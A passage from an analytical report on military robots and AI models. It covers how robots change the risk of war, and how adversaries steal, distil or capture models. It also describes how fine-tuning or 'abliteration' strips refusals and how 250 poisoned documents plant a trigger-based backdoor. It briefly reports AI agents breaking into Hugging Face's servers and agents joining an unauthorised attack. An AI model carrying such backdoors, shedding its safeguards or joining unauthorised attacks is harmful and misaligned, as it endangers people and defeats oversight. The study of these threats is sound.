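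(*y*/0.4)(*p* − *c*ᴀ) + (1 − *y*/0.4)(*p* + *y*)

This is highest when *y* = (0.4 − *c*ᴀ)/2. A bigger demand wins A more land if B gives in but makes war more likely, and A will take more of that risk when war costs it less. The table keeps *p* at 0.6 and assumes that robots cut a state's war costs to a quarter of what they were.

| Who has robots | A's cost | Range of B's possible costs | A's best demand | Chance of war |
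|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0–0.40 | 0.700 | 25% |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0–0.40 | 0.775 | 44% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0–0.10 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Only B | 0.20 | 0–0.10 | 0.600 | 0% |

Robots make war much more likely if only the state making the demand (A) has them. If the defender (B) has them too, the risk is the same as without robots, and if only B has them, the risk disappears. B is more likely to resist when it would lose less by fighting, so A asks for less. These exact results depend on what A knows about B's losses from war, but Fearon proved more generally that this kind of bargaining always carries some risk of war once A's own losses from fighting are small enough.

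A defender's robots can also deter by making the attacker less likely to win. If they reduce *p* from 0.6 to 0.4, war is worth only 0.35 to A, even with A's low cost of 0.05, so A again accepts the equal split. This works even when the attacker sends only machines.

B cannot remove the uncertainty by telling A that it will fight, because B would say the same if it were bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

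States also hide their military strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked immediately. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without giving away its plan. A state with a new drone swarm has a similar problem, because showing a rival how the swarm finds its targets would help the rival defeat the swarm.

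Such disagreements are more dangerous when war brings smaller losses, because the two sides have less room for a deal. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. If war would bring each side losses worth 0.2 of what is at stake, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.7, so a deal is possible. If robots cut A's losses to 0.05, A wants at least 0.75, which is more than B will concede.

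Even states that agree about their strength can go to war if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. This can happen when striking first brings a large advantage. Peace can hold only if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises A's chance of winning by less than *c*ᴀ + *c*ʙ. With costs of 0.2 each, the limit is 0.4. It drops to 0.25 if only A has robots and to 0.1 if both have them. Fearon notes that lower costs of attacking do not create this problem by themselves. He also doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every peaceful deal, though a smaller advantage can make other causes of war worse. Whether robots give an advantage to the side that strikes first depends partly on how fast they act.

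Another case is a rival that is growing stronger. Powell (2006) traces several such failures, including this one, to large and rapid shifts in power. If A is about to receive thousands of combat drones, it may promise not to use them to demand more land, but B has no way to hold A to that promise. In Fearon's version, A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ this year to *p*₂ next year and stays there. B attacks now if

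*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ʙ(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ* is how much next year counts relative to this year. If *δ* is 0.9 and A's chance rises from 0.40 to 0.45, B attacks if war costs it less than half of what the whole territory is worth in a single year. Robots that cut B's cost from 0.6 to 0.2 of a year's value would therefore push it into attacking. Here the danger comes from cheaper war for the declining state, which is trying to protect what it has.

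### Casualties and public support

Whether robots make war politically easier depends on how strongly voters react to casualties. In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. By that rule, cutting casualties from 1,000 to 100 would preserve as much support as cutting them from 10,000 to 1,000, so a government could benefit from robots without eliminating casualties. Later research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler suggests that the purpose of a war and its chances of success matter more to the public than casualties.

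Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the effect of drones directly. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each a fictional news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or protect a government from its internal opponents. These combinations produced 12 versions of the story, each read by about 300 people.

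Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They preferred drones to ground troops for all four aims, and to crewed aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. On a four-point scale, average support fell from just below "somewhat approve" for drones towards "somewhat disapprove" for ground troops. This difference was about as large as the one between men and women, and no larger than the one between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

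Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular. Even this may overstate the effect of casualties, because readers might oppose ground troops for other reasons, such as fear of a long occupation. Polls from 2014 also show that people care about more than the risk to their own side. Americans preferred drones and cruise missiles to piloted aircraft for attacks in Iraq, but a larger share wanted both, possibly because they thought a combined attack would work better.

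*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that later studies found a similar preference for drones among American presidents and national security officials as well as the public. Leaders' preferences matter because they decide whether to attack and can sometimes ignore public opinion. *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter state crisis* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the threshold for using force by making it seem less risky.

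The experiment dealt with air strikes and short news stories, so it is weak evidence about an invasion by ground robots. Walsh and Schulzke argue that more autonomy would add little to public support, because a remote pilot is already safe. That is reasonable for a drone flown from another continent, but a ground robot that could clear buildings and hold territory would save many soldiers who are now at risk. Such robots might lead the public to accept wars that drones alone could not win.

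### Wargames with a lost drone and a lost crew

Drones may still make a crisis less likely to escalate, because a government has less reason to avenge a machine than a crew. Lin-Greenberg tested this in seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people on board. The scenario was otherwise the same.

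All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that recommended a strike were exactly the three that had lost a crew. For so few games, that is fairly strong evidence that the type of aircraft mattered.

The players' discussions help explain the result. A member of one drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams joked about the loss, but they also proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a show of force and threats of retaliation if it happened again, mainly to prevent further attacks. The teams that lost a crew wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack and, in two cases, to send forces into its territory to recover the bodies. Even these teams tried to choose targets that would keep the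 conflict limited.

A survey of 158 American military officers gave a similar result. Given five options ranging from no action to an air strike, they chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had survived and been captured or rescued, so the officers were reacting to more than the number of deaths.

The wargames have limits. The players were Americans with military experience, but elected politicians usually make such decisions and may worry more about voters. Nobody played Katunia, so the games ended before it could respond. The Predator was also an ageing drone that cost only about $4 million. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting down drones, especially if the country losing them has few.

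In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought the rival would not retaliate. A policy of not retaliating for lost drones could therefore lead to more losses.

### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. Trump said it made a big difference that nobody had been on board.

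The case is less reassuring than that outcome suggests, because the United States nearly bombed Iran over the loss of an unmanned drone. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due to begin. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of the drone. If the general had predicted five deaths, Trump might have let the strikes go ahead.

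Other cases also suggest that states show more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crew. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But losing a crew does not always lead to an attack. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon ordered no strike.

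Lin-Greenberg expects drones to cause more confrontations, but mostly less intense ones, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. The number of wars could therefore rise or fall. Suppose two rivals have ten confrontations a decade, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, for an average of 0.5 wars a decade. If drones triple the number of confrontations and cut the risk in each to 1 per cent, the average falls to 0.3. If the risk falls only to 3 per cent, the average rises to 0.9. Nobody has measured both effects together. The wargames measure only what happens after the loss of an aircraft, and the surveys only support for launching an attack.

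### Retaliation against civilians

A weaker state that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers might kill the attacker's civilians instead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some states without autonomous weapons to turn to terrorism and assassination, for revenge or to deter an attack. In Fearon's model, such attacks would raise *c*ᴀ again. A government that expected bombs in its own cities would find an invasion with robots less attractive, although the harm would fall on civilians.

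An enemy with fewer soldiers to attack might plausibly attack more civilians, but the evidence for this is thin. Armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan attacked civilians even when they had plenty of foreign soldiers to attack. Russia sends thousands of drones against Ukrainian cities while fighting Ukrainian soldiers at the front. Since attacks on civilians happen without a shortage of military targets, it is hard to tell how many more a shortage would cause. A state facing robots could also attack the factories that make them, the bases that launch them or the people who steer them.

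The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a moral version of the problem in 2002, in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. A soldier is morally permitted to kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong, such as a frightened conscript. Kahn's explanation was that each endangers the other, so both have a right to defend themselves. If one side can kill without any risk, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves, and the usual justification for killing the conscript disappears. The paradox is that a state should try to protect its own soldiers, but if it succeeds completely, it loses its moral permission to kill the enemy's.

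Kahn concluded that riskless warfare has to become policing, which has different rules. Police need evidence about what a particular person has done or is about to do, and may not kill people simply for wearing the wrong uniform. A robot that can recognise a soldier but cannot judge whether that individual deserves to be attacked would not meet this standard.

One objection to Kahn's argument is that a soldier who poses no danger to a distant drone pilot may still threaten other people. A Ukrainian pilot who stops a Russian assault is protecting the infantry in its path, even if the pilot is safe. The laws of war also allow snipers and bomber crews to attack soldiers who have no way to shoot back. Kahn's argument is strongest where a powerful state attacks a weak one without putting any of its own people in danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear wars of aggression most in this case.

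The war in Ukraine is still dangerous for drone pilots, because each side hunts the other's. Moving pilots further from the front makes them safer but can endanger civilians. Operators in a distant city, like the drivers of some of Khartiia's robots, are lawful targets, but a missile aimed at them could also kill the people next door.

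## How an adversary could take a machine's model and put it to use

A robot that replaces a soldier in battle carries software that the enemy may obtain. An adversary can get a model in four ways: the developer publishes its weights, a thief copies them, a rival trains another model on its answers, or enemy troops recover a robot that carries it. The first three have so far mostly involved large language models, which have billions of weights, run in data centres, and write text and code. A recovered drone is more likely to hold a small vision model that recognises vehicles.

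### Open-weight models in military use

An army can download an open-weight model for free, fine-tune it, and run it on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. The army still needs examples of the work it wants the model to do, and it has to connect the model to its sensors or weapons and test the result.

Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang (2024) found a clear case in a Chinese research paper. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They started from Llama 2 13B, a language model with 13 billion weights that the American company Meta released in 2023. According to The Decoder, they then trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised,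 but it could not take the model back.

If each record ran to 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), the researchers added 20 million tokens to the 2 trillion on which Meta had trained the model. Nearly all of ChatBIT's ability would then have come from Meta's training. But the paper describes a research project, and ChatBIT answers military questions rather than controlling machines.

Chinese forces have since turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes its weights. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, cite procurement documents that show the PLA adopting DeepSeek's models, and PLA experts who want to build them into the whole chain from sensors to commanders. Taiwan News (2025) reports that about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations mentioned DeepSeek that year. The state arms maker Norinco has shown the P60,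 a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) calls it "powered by DeepSeek", but it is unclear from this whether the model drives the vehicle or only plans its tasks.

Tenders show what an army wants, which it may not get. In November 2024, the PLA asked for robot dogs to find and clear explosives, but International Business Times UK notes that it is unclear whether anyone filled the order. DeepSeek is also a domestic supplier, so China took nothing from an enemy in this case. DeepSeek's weights are available to Taiwan and the United States as well.

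A model on an army's own computers is hard for outsiders to switch off. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, describes a researcher with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who used Claude to build software that ranks air-defence targets and assigns jamming aircraft to them. The researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the researcher had also connected the software to a second model on an internal network that Anthropic could not reach.

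### Why fine-tuning can remove refusals

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a bomb. They usually do this with a small amount of extra training, after the model has learned to write and reason from an enormous quantity of text. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further to make it answer. The model still has the knowledge it needs to answer, and it often takes little training to bring it out.

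Users can also remove a model's refusals without further training, a practice known as "abliteration", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS in October 2026 that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

Researchers have had some success with leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had survived. Removing the text did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. They could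 still use dangerous information if a user supplied it with the question.

If a developer filtered military knowledge out of a model, an army could easily supply it from its own manuals, maps and weapons data. The developer would also struggle to filter it out without making the model worse at civilian work, because military knowledge overlaps with ordinary engineering, aviation and geography. A finding that Anthropic reported in September 2026 adds to the doubt about filtering. When its researchers trained a model on a stronger model's answers, the trained model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the answers hardly touched on those subjects, because better reasoning carries over from one subject to another.

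Refusals matter more when an army wants a language model to plan strikes or write guidance code than on the drone itself. A vision model that marks tanks returns only labels and positions, so it has no refusals to remove.

Open weights help defenders too. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them. After OpenAI's software agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work.

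### Theft of weights

A thief can copy the same file without the developer's consent, and perhaps without the developer noticing, because the original stays in place. In a 2024 study, RAND, an American research institute, explained that the weights attract thieves because they hold the product of all the data, computing and research that went into training. The study found 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also set out five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop the most capable states.

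According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on that scale, which leaves them open to attack by states. The claim came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. It concerned weaknesses, not an actual theft.

Large models are a little harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A language model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and the owner may notice the traffic in that time. A small drone's 20-megabyte vision model takes less than a fifth of a second to send over the same connection.

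Drone suppliers probably also have weaker security than the big AI companies, and hackers already target them. Anthropic describes a group linked to Russian state espionage that exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, the hackers worked out how the system fitted together, which parts it contained and who supplied them. They also learned of an unannounced product.

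This is the closest documented case to the theft of a drone's trained model, but Anthropic does not mention model weights among the stolen material. A development kit explains how to build on a system and may or may not contain the model itself. Anthropic knows of the theft because the hackers used Claude in their operations, so it can't see similar groups that use other tools.

A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model, but without the knowledge to improve it, they will fall behind once the owner trains a better one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds 44 ways to attack that knowledge, which is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a short conversation.

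### Distillation

In distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions and train a weaker one to give the same answers. They never need the strong model's weights or source code, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. If the strong model answers a question *x* with the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the weaker model's error is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

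where *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to each word of the answer, given the question and the words before it. A word to which it gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the error, and a word to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Training reduces this sum over millions of answers.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

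The company's figures from September are much higher. The daily averages in the table assume steady traffic over the whole period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 10 days in June | over 3 million | 300,000 |
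| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |

Better detection may explain part of the rise. The totals also do not measure how much the rivals gained, because not every exchange becomes training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also advises American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied models perform worse. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling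 models* (2026).

Some details in the advisory cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. China denies the accusations and says the United States has "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

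Even so, Anthropic's claims are detailed. The company traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place.

Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can build distilled abilities into military systems, and that its safeguards do not carry over to the copies. DeepSeek's models appear in PLA tenders, so some of what they learned from American models may already be in Chinese military software, though no published evidence ties a particular weapon to distillation.

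Secrets can also leak to the owner of the model being copied. DeepSeek silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. One of those customers was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the requests gave Anthropic live credentials for a Russian government database.

Distilling a drone's vision model is harder to begin, because nobody offers it online. But an enemy that recovers a working drone could feed it pictures and record its outputs. At 30 pictures a second, the drone would label about 2.6 million in a day. The enemy could use these labels to copy much of what the model does without reading its weights.

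### Why expendable machines are easier to capture

A force that plans to lose machines can expect the enemy to capture some of them. Many explode or burn, but others run out of battery, lose their link or fail to detonate. Suppose one lost drone in a thousand comes down in good enough condition for the enemy to recover its model. If a force lost 10,000 drones a month, the enemy would recover about ten copies of the model every month. If only one in 10,000 did, the enemy would still have a 63 per cent chance of recovering at least one copy within a month. For an air force that loses 20 aircraft in a whole war, the chance would be 2 per cent at the higher rate of one in a thousand.

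When drones share a model, an adversary needs to recover only one copy to obtain it, so the price of a lost drone understates the loss. A commander who can reasonably accept losing a $500 drone may still be wrong to accept losing the model inside it, which could have cost millions to train. Low prices also make protection harder to afford, since a $50 security chip would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $500 drone but almost nothing to the cost of a fighter jet.

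The enemy gains a working model and can study its weaknesses, including ways to mislead it, but does not get the training data or the next update. If the owner replaces the model every four weeks and the enemy needs six to extract and adapt it, the enemy will always be using a retired version, though much of what it learns may still apply to the new one.

Studying a captured weapon, as Ukraine's specialists did with the V2U, is easier than fitting its model into a weapon of one's own.

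### The American drone in Iran and the Iranian drone in America

The best-known copies of captured drones reproduce the airframe rather than the software. In December 2011 an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, came down in Iran almost intact. Iran said its electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed a full-size copy in 2014 and later built smaller drones with the same flying-wing shape. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Israeli officials said its design was based on the RQ-170.

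More than six years had passed since the capture. Iranian engineers could measure the airframe, but they still had to find engines, materials and electronics and learn to build with them. The copy's similar appearance is also poor evidence that it performed as well as the original. People on the ground controlled the RQ-170 over a satellite link, so whatever Iran learned from the aircraft's computers, there is no sign that Iran obtained a trained model that could find targets.

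The United States later copied the Shahed to make LUCAS, and American engineers had a captured one to study. They adopted its triangular wing and rear propeller but used their own electronics. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it had little decision-making software to copy.

An enemy needs a factory to copy a machine's body but only a file transfer to copy its model. These cases are therefore little guide to how quickly an enemy could use a captured model, but they suggest that the rest of the weapon could take much longer to copy.

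### What a stolen model cannot do alone

A language model is poorly suited to flying a small drone. The drone's flight controller corrects the motors hundreds of times a second to keep it level, whereas a language model takes two seconds to compose an answer. A drone moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. ChatBIT's parent model is also large, at 26 gigabytes, which is 1,300 times the size of a compact vision model.

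A drone's vision model depends on the drone's camera. A model trained on daylight pictures taken at a certain height may fail with a thermal camera or from a different angle. A Ukrainian model trained to find Russian vehicles is also of limited use to Russia until someone retrains it to find Ukrainian ones, and the two armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks.

A small team may find it easier to train its own model than to steal one. Anthropic describes a group of Russian freelancers who worked on software for a swarm of FPV drones in 2026. They trained their own vision model on publicly available combat footage from Ukraine that they had collected online, so they needed no stolen weights. They sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and listed Russian systems as safe.

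The same case shows why language models still matter. The freelancers used Claude to write the swarm's coordination and final-guidance software. Their design also put a small language model on each drone to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The drone could select people as targets and detonate without human approval. The freelancers tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the drones flew. Anthropic judges that the freelancers were not a Russian state body, and could not verify their claims of state funding.

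A group in northern Yemen similarly used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket. Its test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic could ban both groups because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, which would not have been the case with an open-weight, stolen or distilled model.

How much an adversary gains from a stolen model depends on what else it lacks. China can build drones in vast numbers, so a better recognition model might help it a great deal. An armed group with no supply of motors, batteries or explosives would gain much less, though it could fit the model to a few dozen commercial drones.

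### Encryption and erasure on capture

A drone can store its model encrypted, so the file is useless without a key. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the key must be on board during the flight. Engineers can keep the key in a chip that resists tampering, or load it just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. With the second method, a crash that cuts the power makes the model unreadable, but a drone that lands softly with its battery connected may still hold the key. Giving each drone a different key doesn't solve the problem, because every key unlocks a copy of the same model.

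Encryption also cannot stop an enemy from showing pictures to a working drone and recording its outputs. To prevent that, the drone has to detect that it has been captured, then erase its model or stop operating. The simplest sign is a lost radio link, but jammers cut links all the time, and if drones shut down whenever that happened, an enemy could disable a whole fleet by jamming it. This sign is also unusable for drones with autonomous modes, which are supposed to keep working without a link and whose models are the most worth protecting. A hard landing or an opened case is a better sign of capture, though it can come too late.

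Even people on the spot can fail to destroy secret material before an adversary captures it. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft with a crew of 24 collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had not finished destroying the secret equipment and documents on board when Chinese troops took the aircraft.

Even if automatic erasure usually works, an enemy is likely to get a readable model once a force has lost enough machines. If erasure works 95 per cent of the time on the ten recoverable drones in the earlier example, the enemy has about a 39 per cent chance of getting a readable model in any one month and is almost certain to get one within a year. Protection can therefore delay the enemy, which is most useful to an owner who replaces the model often. The owner can also limit what the enemy learns from each lost machine by loading only what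 the mission needs. A drone sent to attack radars does not have to carry a model that also recognises tanks, trucks and boats.

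## How one model in thousands of machines can be corrupted or fail at once

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 robots and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each mission. If each fails for its own reasons, such as a loose wire or a bad battery, about 10 will typically fail per mission, and 30 or more will fail only about once in five million missions. If a fault in a shared model instead disables all 1,000 on one mission in 100, the average is still 10 failures per mission.

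An army that needs 1,000 working robots can prepare for independent failures by sending 1,030, but a shared fault would disable the 30 spares along with the rest. A factory can replace ten robots a day, but losing 1,000 in an hour opens a gap in the front, and the new robots will have the same fault until engineers find it. An enemy who knows about the fault may also be able to trigger it on the day of an attack, in which case the 1 per cent chance of failure no longer applies.

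Most fleets fall between these extremes. If *n* robots each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number that fail, which measures how far it swings around its average, is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two robots, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. A correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance for 1,000 robots 11 times as large. The fleet is then no more predictable than 91 robots that fail independently. A fleet of 10,000 would be no more predictable than 99 such robots, so buying more copies hardly helps.

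| How the fault arises | What an attacker needs | When the owner is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error in unfamiliar conditions | Nothing | In a realistic test, or at the first failure in the field |
| Image that deceives the model | Control of something the camera sees, and ideally a copy of the model | When people review footage of missed or mistaken targets |
| Poisoned training data | A way to add examples before training | When someone inspects the data, or when the trigger appears |
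| Backdoor planted by an insider or supplier | Control of the training or of the finished weights | Possibly not until the trigger appears |
| Compromised update | Access to the system that builds or sends out updates | Within minutes if the machines crash, after months if they seem to work |

### Errors in unfamiliar conditions

A rule that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an example from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In June 2025, crews testing drone boats for Replicator towed them out of a Californian harbour with their autonomy software switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a command that disabled its safety lock, and the software came on. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat.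 The drone boat sped off, swerved and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. He was not seriously injured.

Only one boat malfunctioned, but any other boat with the same software and rule would probably have behaved the same way on a tow rope. A month earlier, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when a group of them running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled together. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m., according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

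Machines can also fail together without a fault in their model, because they depend on the same radio signals. On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour during a light show. According to Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour*, the operator, SkyMagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" that stopped drones from tracking their positions properly. The show used about 1,000 drones, according to ScienceAlert's *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*. If each drone had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, losing 89 would have been practically impossible. An army that gave its drones different models but the same radio could still suffer this kind of failure.

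Machines that communicate can also spread bad behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating software agents joined a single unauthorised attack.

### Images that deceive a vision model

Armies have long used dummy tanks to fool enemy pilots. A vision model can also mistake one object for another because of a pattern that a person would hardly notice.

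Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why tiny changes to an image can fool a model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a model's score for "tank" is the sum of 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that changes every pixel by 0.01 typically moves the score by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change is instead chosen to lower the score, it falls by 10, over 300 times as much. Each pixel has changed no more than before, so the picture still looks like a tank to a person. This is why a model can perform well in tests with dust and rain and still fail against a pattern designed to fool it.

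Such patterns can also work on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their model misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames. A drone is harder to fool than a camera on a road, because it may view a vehicle from any height or direction, through smoke or with a thermal camera.

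The attacker can put a deceptive pattern on something the drone's camera will record, without touching the drone or its software. A captured copy of the model makes the pattern easier to design, but the attacker may not need one. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images designed to fool one network often fool another trained on different data. A defender against the V2U, for example, could search for patterns that might deceive it by studying the public version of YOLOv5.

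When such a pattern works, the owner may see only drones missing their targets, which also happens for many ordinary reasons. If the drones have no radio link, there may be no footage to explain the misses.

### What 250 poisoned documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many planted examples it takes to poison a language model. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

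Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They poisoned the training text with 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, and ran each combination three times. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The 250 documents that were enough to poison the largest model made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical for large models. At 0.1 per cent, a rate used in one earlier experiment, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little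 to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

In further tests, a trigger's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. One trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, so an owner who keeps training a model may partly repair it without knowing it was poisoned.

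Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to do something complex, such as stealing data. But an enemy may not need complex behaviour. If a symbol on a roof made a drone's vision model stop detecting vehicles, that failure would be comparably simple, and it would protect every vehicle under such a roof. The number 250 may not carry over to vision models, which train on labelled pictures instead of web pages.

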